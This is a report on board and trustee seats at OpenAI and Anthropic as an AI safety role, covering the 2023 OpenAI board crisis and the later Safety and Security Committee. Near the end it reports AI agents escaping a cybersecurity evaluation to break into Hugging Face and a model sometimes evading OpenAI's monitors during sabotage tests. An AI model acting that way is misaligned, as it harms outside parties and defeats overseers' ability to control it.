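# Serving on AI company boards and trusts as an AI safety governance role

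## Board seats and their powers before November 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable AI systems, are legally accountable to small bodies with a stated purpose beyond profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is controlled by a nonprofit and answers to that nonprofit's board. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, answers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors. People who think advanced AI could do catastrophic harm have joined both bodies, starting in 2017, hoping to make the companies more careful. People disagree about how much these seats can achieve, especially since November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

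### Directors, observers and trustees

Both companies were formed under Delaware law, as most large American companies are. Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* makes a corporation's board responsible for managing the business or directing the people who manage it. At sizeable companies, the board directs the managers. It decides by majority vote and can delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the board's decisions include setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives. Some of the largest transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

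The chief executive handles nearly everything else. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Holden Karnofsky draws on years of sitting on nonprofit boards to describe the usual pattern. Three to ten people, most with other jobs, meet every few months to hear updates and approve a budget, following an agenda that the staff largely wrote. A majority could immediately fire the chief executive or dissolve the organization, but board members mostly rubber-stamp decisions and "often know almost nothing about the organization they have complete power over". Karnofsky guesses that about half of this applies to for-profit boards too.

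Directors can be uninformed even though they have a legal right to company records. According to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019), a director can inspect a company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, a broader right than a stockholder has. Enforcing this right can be slow and adversarial. In one Delaware case, a director had to sue his own company, which was under investigation for Medicaid fraud, to get materials that the other directors were already receiving.

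A board observer attends the same meetings as directors but has no vote. Investors often ask for this role when they can't get a full seat. *The Board Observer*, by Gasaway and Winter, explains that an observer owes the company no fiduciary duty (the legal duty to act loyally and carefully on its behalf) and has no right to information beyond what a contract grants. Those contracts usually let the company withhold confidential legal advice, because sharing it with an outsider can destroy the privilege that protects it, and many let it withhold trade secrets too. An observer can question and persuade directors, but the company can often exclude the observer from discussions of the most sensitive items.

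A trustee in a structure like Anthropic's has less direct influence over the company than a director does. A Delaware company can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. If a trust holds the shares, its trustees choose those directors but don't manage the company or vote on matters such as who is chief executive or whether to release a model. The directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, regardless of who elected them.

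### Whom a director serves

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the corporation and its stockholders. They can consider public safety only so far as doing so also serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). But under the "business judgment rule", courts do not second-guess a decision that directors with no conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. An ordinary board could therefore hold back a dangerous product if it honestly believed that the delay protected the company.

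A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and that public purpose. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the people it is meant to benefit cannot enforce it. Only stockholders can, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A director whose decision is informed and disinterested also meets the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

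A Delaware court first applied that test to a change of control in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had run short of cash and accepted rescue terms that could raise two lenders' holding from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the case because PBC directors do not have to seek the highest price and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. The ruling protects a board that gives up revenue to reduce AI risk, but also one that considers the risk and chooses the revenue.

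A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's articles of incorporation say its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) "benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted this wording in 2025 as part of a campaign against the company's restructuring. State attorneys general oversee such charities, but nobody else is above the directors, and only their fellow directors can remove them. Karnofsky considers this a defect because it leaves the board with almost no accountability. The same arrangement makes a nonprofit board hard for investors to capture, and OpenAI's design depended on it.

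### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and found within a few years that it needed billions of dollars for computing power. To raise this money, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, and anything beyond the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

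The operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain later quoted, put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit also had unusually direct control of the business. As Rob Wiblin pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, the nonprofit was the general partner and could tell the business what to do. A shareholder in a corporation has to work through the directors.

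On paper, this was about as strong a position as a safety-minded director could ask for. But investors and employees had a large financial stake in the board's decisions. Microsoft had invested $1 billion, a sum that passed $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*. Employees held capped shares. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) describes investors who balked at backing the company because Altman, its chief executive, held no equity.

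Altman described the board's power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) repeated the remark in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that November, after the board had tried to remove him.

### How people worried about AI risk got seats

The first seat came with a grant. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include catastrophic risk from AI, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

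Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", more than on the money itself. It expected the leading industry labs to be essential in hosting safety research and giving it standing in the field. If transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only study the risks. It also thought that nobody could plan well ten years ahead, and that being close to OpenAI would help it react as things changed. Karnofsky meant to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their makers intend) and for serious analysis of future policy problems. One of the questions Open Philanthropy planned to review later was whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but little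 information that would answer it has become public.

The price drew criticism at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman reasoned that if the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously an endorsement from people known for worrying about AI. Giving that endorsement is a real drawback, whether or not the director ever changes a decision.

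The grant page also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. By 2021 the Amodeis were building Anthropic. Karnofsky resigned that autumn, citing the potential conflict, according to *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from tax filings and archived web pages.

Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* describes her as an adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and a former chief executive of a company that modeled cities in software. Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined in September 2021. She had earlier worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy. In OpenAI's (2021) announcement, Altman praised her understanding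 of AI "with an emphasis on safety".

Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose Toner as his successor. A reader replied under the timeline that the seat had come with a three-year deal that had long expired by then, so Karnofsky could only have nominated her. Loeber also objects that Toner and McCauley were too closely linked to hold two of the board's six votes, since both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had largely funded.

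The six in November 2023 were these:

| Director | Main position | On the board since |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chair of the board | 2017 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | 2017 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | April 2018 |
| Tasha McCauley | RAND Corporation | 2018 |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University | September 2021 |

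OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, announced in March that he was leaving to avoid a conflict with his other AI interests. Semafor reported that Altman had insisted on it and that Hoffman was privately unhappy. Shivon Zilis, a technology executive, left the same month without a public explanation. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president, as Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023) noted. Nobody replaced them, although Altman had been trying to add directors.

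The board had shrunk from nine members a year earlier to six, so it needed four votes to act instead of five. The three directors from outside the company could now pass any motion with the support of one insider.

### What a seat could change

A board's most important power is replacing the chief executive. Karnofsky judges board members by whether they would get the chief executive replaced when that serves the mission, and only then. Doing so requires a majority, evidence that did not come from the chief executive, and a successor whom the staff will work for. The board's legal powers provide only the votes. Employees can still resign and investors can still withhold further funding, even if a contract has a purple box at the top.

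OpenAI's board could also, in principle, have blocked a release, since the nonprofit could give the business direct orders. To use that power, directors have to hear about a product before it ships, which is far from certain when they meet every few months. They also need someone outside the team that wants to launch it to tell them how dangerous it is. Wiblin and Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert at UCLA, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI's board needed its own money, independent staff and access to information. This is in some tension with the standard advice to directors. Karnofsky wants them to stay out of the way on most matters and step in on a few, including big irreversible risks. But whether a particular model poses such a risk is a technical question, which a part-time board without staff is badly placed to answer.

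A single director can request information without a majority, but it is hard to know what to ask for. Karnofsky suggests naming one director as a liaison who talks to employees in confidence, and routinely scheduling sessions without the chief executive so that nobody has to look disloyal by requesting one. Even then, he finds, staff are often reluctant to speak openly. It is also hard for a director to use this information outside the boardroom, because the duty of loyalty generally includes keeping the company's secrets.

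In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned for Karnofsky to use his board seat mostly to give advice, by showing up every week and arguing for certain kinds of work. This takes time and the goodwill of the company's leaders, and an observer or a trusted outsider could do much of it. But that goodwill can become a problem. Karnofsky warns against directors who know little about the organization but value their friendship with its chief executive, because they will not force a confrontation when one is needed.

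A director's most lasting influence may be over who joins the board next. Directors of a nonprofit like OpenAI's choose their own successors, so the majority can preserve the board's concern for safety or let it die out. To preserve that concern, directors need good candidates and have to choose among them themselves rather than leave the choice to the chief executive. If Semafor's account of Reid Hoffman's exit is right, OpenAI's board had already given up some control over its membership by early 2023. The reader who corrected Loeber attributed the three unfilled seats to a stalemate among the remaining directors.

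### Board service as a career

Career advice for people worried about AI says more about jobs than about board seats. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* recommends some staff roles at the leading companies because, it says, much important safety, governance and security work happens there. Openings for directors are advertised mostly at small charities. *Apply or nominate someone to join the boards of Effective Ventures Foundation* promised the charity's new trustees the "potential to make a major impact" at a pivotal time. In 2026 the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a volunteer seat at a nonprofit that supports educational content on AI safety. The listing was labeled "direct high impact", and the work included quarterly remote meetings and reviews of strategy and budgets. The Good Governance Project keeps a directory of candidates for such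 boards and helps organizations choose among them.

Serving on a small charity's board is reasonable practice for serving on OpenAI's, but not an obvious way to get a seat there. Karnofsky's seat came with a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Toner had a record in AI policy and had worked at the same funder. Karnofsky's criteria for choosing directors apply to both kinds of board. He thinks fame and fundraising ability are poor reasons to pick a director, and that narrow expertise usually is too. He would look for someone who cares enough about the mission to start a fight over it, but who can also sit through years of meetings where that isn't necessary.

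## The OpenAI board crisis and Helen Toner's accounts of it

Four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and lost the ensuing fight within five days. They said very little at the time about their reasons. Most of what is now public comes from Helen Toner, who has since given several accounts, and from witnesses in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The court ruled against Musk in 2026, as KQED's *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics* notes, but it did not rule on whether the board was right to fire Altman.

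### The case against Altman

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board departures of 2023 created that majority.

That fall Sutskever took his concerns to the three outside directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology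 officer. According to Reuters, Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

On November 16 the four directors signed a document that fired Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, later said nobody had involved him.

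### From the firing to Altman's return

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Altman testified they wouldn't give him any either, and that he warned them a blog post was a terrible way to announce his departure. Brockman lost his board seat and was supposed to stay on as president, but he quit.

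On Saturday, November 18, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled Toner telling them about a proposal for Anthropic to join OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which side made the first approach. On a later call, Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors being much more supportive, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner disputed his account on social media after his deposition came out. In her own testimony, she confirmed that the board had discussed a merger and making Dario Amodei OpenAI's chief executive. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk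 and Sam Altman’s battle*).

The merger talks made the directors' motives easier to attack, whoever proposed the merger. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer linked Toner to her former employer Open Philanthropy, then to Holden Karnofsky, and through him to his wife, Daniela Amodei.

The directors had been talking to Altman about coming back, but on the night of Sunday, November 19, they replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team (Fortune, 2023).

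On Monday, November 20, employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They demanded that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Field puts the signatures at more than 750, and the LessWrong post *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* puts them at about 95% of employees, which implies a total staff of just under 800. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later explained that he hadn't wanted OpenAI to be destroyed, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

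On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, took the third seat. In messages to the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer and promised an independent review of what had happened. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

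### Toner's accounts

Toner first told her side to the Wall Street Journal on December 7, 2023. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that she said the firing was about trust, not AI safety, and declined to give details. She also said that an OpenAI lawyer had urged her to resign, telling her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she stayed. Toner considered this an "intimidation tactic" and replied that even OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

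Toner had a point about the law, since the directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, but it was a terrible thing to tell the company's employees. Sutskever recalled her saying much the same to OpenAI's executives during the crisis, and the employees quoted the remark in their letter. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but that it was "definitely" not true in November 2023.

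Toner and McCauley (2024) gave the second account in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an article published in *The Economist* on May 26, 2024. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's structure could be a model for the industry, but that their experience had changed their minds. They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI.

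Two days later Toner gave her most detailed public explanation, on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). Altman had withheld information from the board for years, she said, and sometimes lied to it outright. She gave four examples:

- The directors learned about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
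- He repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked.
- In October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

Toner said Altman could explain away any one of these, but together they left the directors unable to believe him, and he was their main source of information about the company. Then two executives told the directors about a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. The board told almost nobody except its lawyers what it was planning, because the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

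Toner also said that employees revolted because they heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. She said some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares in a planned tender offer, and others were afraid that Altman would retaliate against anyone who didn't support him.

Toner has been a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast twice, first in 2019, before she joined OpenAI's board. The second episode came out on November 5, 2025, according to *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), a notice from her employer, CSET. In that interview, she stood by the big decisions, though she understood why the firing looked amateurish from outside. She said the directors had considered almost everything that critics said they should have done, and had good reasons not to do it.

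Toner also said that she was the only director with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. Silicon Valley could not destroy her reputation in Washington, and she thought this had helped make the board's decision possible. People choosing directors could consider professional independence from Silicon Valley as well as concern for safety, which is perhaps the more common of the two among people who know the AI industry well.

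### How well the claims hold up

OpenAI published a summary of the WilmerHale review in March 2024. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the board's November statement accurately described its reasons, and that a loss of trust led to Altman's removal, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

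Much of this agrees with Toner, who had also said the issue was trust. But WilmerHale's finding about safety doesn't refute her complaint that the board couldn't find out whether the company's safety processes worked, which is a problem even if no particular product is dangerous. The new board wrote the summary and did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check what WilmerHale concluded about any individual incident.

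Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's claims in *The Economist* on May 30, 2024. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they relied mainly on the review. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" (Benzinga, *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'*). Their experience is weak evidence of how Altman treated the previous directors, because Taylor and Summers had just confirmed him in his job.

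The LessWrong post goes through Toner's podcast claims one at a time. It rates her claim about ChatGPT as true but not clearly important. Altman replied that the launch was a low-key research preview, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. OpenAI said that it had temporarily put the Startup Fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. Both are cases of withholding information, and Toner did not accuse Altman of lying about either, but they give some indication of how little the board knew. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

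The claim about safety processes is more serious. Toner gave no details to support it in 2024, but some came out at the trial. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* identifies the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the red flags for the board. In his memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. But Sutskever had heard this only from Murati, and he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

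The New York Times reported that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, which McCauley called "absolutely false". The LessWrong author found the evidence equivocal. Jurors later heard a similar story, in which Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that director denied it. The day after Toner's podcast came out, Altman told an interviewer that he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection, but he did not discuss this incident. Sutskever thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported asking her to leave.

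The sworn evidence most strongly supports what Toner said about the two executives. In 2024, lawyers for Sutskever and Murati denied that their clients had approached the board to complain about Altman, and the LessWrong post could only call it one person's word against another's. Sutskever has since described the memo under oath. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, although she described her concerns as entirely about management. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

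Toner got at least one thing wrong when she said on the podcast that Altman had been fired from Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that they had only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Sutskever's memo contained a similar claim, which Murati had passed on to him from another executive.

### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the board had the legal authority to fire Altman but lacked the practical power. Even WilmerHale agreed that the directors had acted within their authority, but nearly all the staff could leave together, and Microsoft was ready to employ them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other". The directors could have been left with legal control of an organization with almost no employees. *As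 Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) concludes from the episode that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they appear.

The settlement suggests the board had some power left. The employees had demanded that every director resign, yet D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats. Taylor and Summers wrote that the old board had asked them to serve, so the departing directors had some influence over who replaced them. They also got an investigation, though it was not public.

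A second explanation is that the board had enough power but used it badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, fully investigating, or giving Altman a chance to respond. Toner confirmed in her testimony that the directors had not heard from Altman or Brockman, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft. Nadella called the firing "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. He had not checked Murati's stories with the people in them because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He also had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

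The directors did not have a successor they could rely on. Murati learned of the decision the evening before, and according to Toner she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the firing, and said that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". This is a fair criticism, but the directors had chosen Murati without making sure that she would defend them.

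Toner's defense is that the directors had to act in secret because Altman would have stopped them. That is plausible, and Sutskever believed it too. It explains why they didn't prepare the staff or Microsoft beforehand, but not why they said so little once Altman knew. They were asking several hundred people to accept a huge risk to their jobs and savings, and the only explanation they gave was one vague sentence. The employees complained in their letter that they had repeatedly asked for specific facts and never received written evidence. Some of the best evidence came from Murati, and the directors may have felt unable to use it without exposing her. If so, they should have settled that with her before they voted.

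Toner and McCauley draw a third lesson, that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Lawfare makes a similar case. Money was involved, since employees had a share sale coming up and Microsoft had an investment to protect, but it is hard to say how many people signed the letter because of it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Others liked Altman, feared him or wanted to keep working with their colleagues. A popular leader of a charity with no investors might also have survived such a clumsy firing.

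The profit incentives probably mattered most in making employees' threat to leave believable. Microsoft had a commercial reason to hire everyone, so employees could reject the board's decision without giving up their work. A clear account of Altman's conduct might have persuaded some of them to stay, but the board never gave one. Toner and McCauley propose government regulation as the remedy. They wrote that without external oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable" (quoted in TIME, 2024). Toner told the magazine that more senior officials had asked for her views that year than in any year before.

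## Safety oversight on OpenAI's rebuilt board, 2024 to 2026

On May 28, 2024, the day Toner's podcast interview came out, OpenAI's new board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and recommend improvements to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five of the company's technical leaders, including the heads of alignment and security, were also members, so most of the committee was reviewing work its own members had done or managed. Toner had complained that the old board depended on Altman for its information about safety, and Altman was now a member of the committee reviewing the company's safety processes.

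That September, the board rebuilt the committee without Altman or the staff. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter as chair. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and researches AI safety. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

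### The agreements with California and Delaware

Three months later, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would not control. The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and give money to causes such as health care and education. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan, describes how the attorneys general of California and Delaware pushed OpenAI into a different one. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and a special class of shares that lets it choose the directors.

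OpenAI made its commitments in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and in similar terms to Delaware, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes. These are the ones that matter most for safety:

- Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although Rob Wiblin noted on the podcast that two-thirds of the company's other investors can do that too.
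- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The SSC belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and gets all the information its directors get.
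- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to be someone who wasn't on the company's board.

The mission-only rule is much stronger than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance its purpose against profit. But the nonprofit gave up its general power to direct the business. It now directly controls only safety and security, terms that OpenAI has not publicly defined. Whitmer thinks the SSC can arguably decide what they cover. He called the outcome "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been", though clearly better than the original proposal.

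Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the SSC already had. They added outside enforcement, since either attorney general can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments. However, the memorandum only requires the Foundation to notify California before materially changing the SSC's authority, not to get the state's consent.

That gap matters because the two boards are nearly the same. When the restructuring went through, Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also a director of the company. So if the Foundation used its power to fire the company's board, its directors would mostly be firing themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that Whitmer writes for, counted six of the Foundation's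 ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, an SSC member whose company, Quora, runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training on their duties from outside lawyers and the company's compliance officer.

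### How a release gets decided

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for judging whether a model is safe enough to release. As Stokel-Walker describes the process, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The SSC can intervene if it disagrees. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreements envision a "pretty active role" for the committee.

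It is not clear whether the SSC must approve a release or whether a release can proceed unless the SSC objects. Under the California memorandum, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. If approval is required, the company has to bring its evidence to the committee and wait; otherwise, the committee has to notice a problem first and then overrule a chief executive who has already decided.

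Kolter has the expertise to judge a safety test, but in November 2025 Whitmer described the SSC as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, and thought it would be "a big failure mode" if that didn't change. Wiblin said dozens of staff and technical advisers wouldn't be excessive, and wondered whether the members would have the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars.

The company must lend the Foundation staff, research and access to models without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. This could give the SSC capable researchers quickly, though they would be assessing their own employer. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that anyone, borrowed or hired, had been working full time on oversight. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive.

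Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation doesn't need to do itself. His description is still worrying, because the Foundation's committee is meant to be able to overrule the company on safety.

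### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter, who testified at the same trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

So the SSC has delayed some model releases. Nobody has said publicly which models were delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Kolter's description could fit either a week spent waiting for a missing test result or three months spent fixing a dangerous model. The SSC is not publicly known to have stopped a release altogether.

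The committee's hardest test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server in early July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The SSC's power to halt releases is not much use when a model does damage during testing, but its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, and these were safety and security decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in.

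OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards and a revision of the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which is substantial for a company short of computing power. The SSC may have insisted on some of these changes, but no public record shows that it did. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

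On September 3, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had planned to specify safeguards for Critical models in its Preparedness Framework before it had such a model. Not For Private Gain complained that the company had instead designated Astra Critical without updating the framework, and was improvising.

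OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had stronger protections against misuse and was better aligned than the previous model. But it was also harder to monitor, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. An independent committee ought to weigh this sort of mixed evidence. The SSC had the power to stop the release and evidently did not use it, but the overview does not mention the committee or explain the committee's reasoning.

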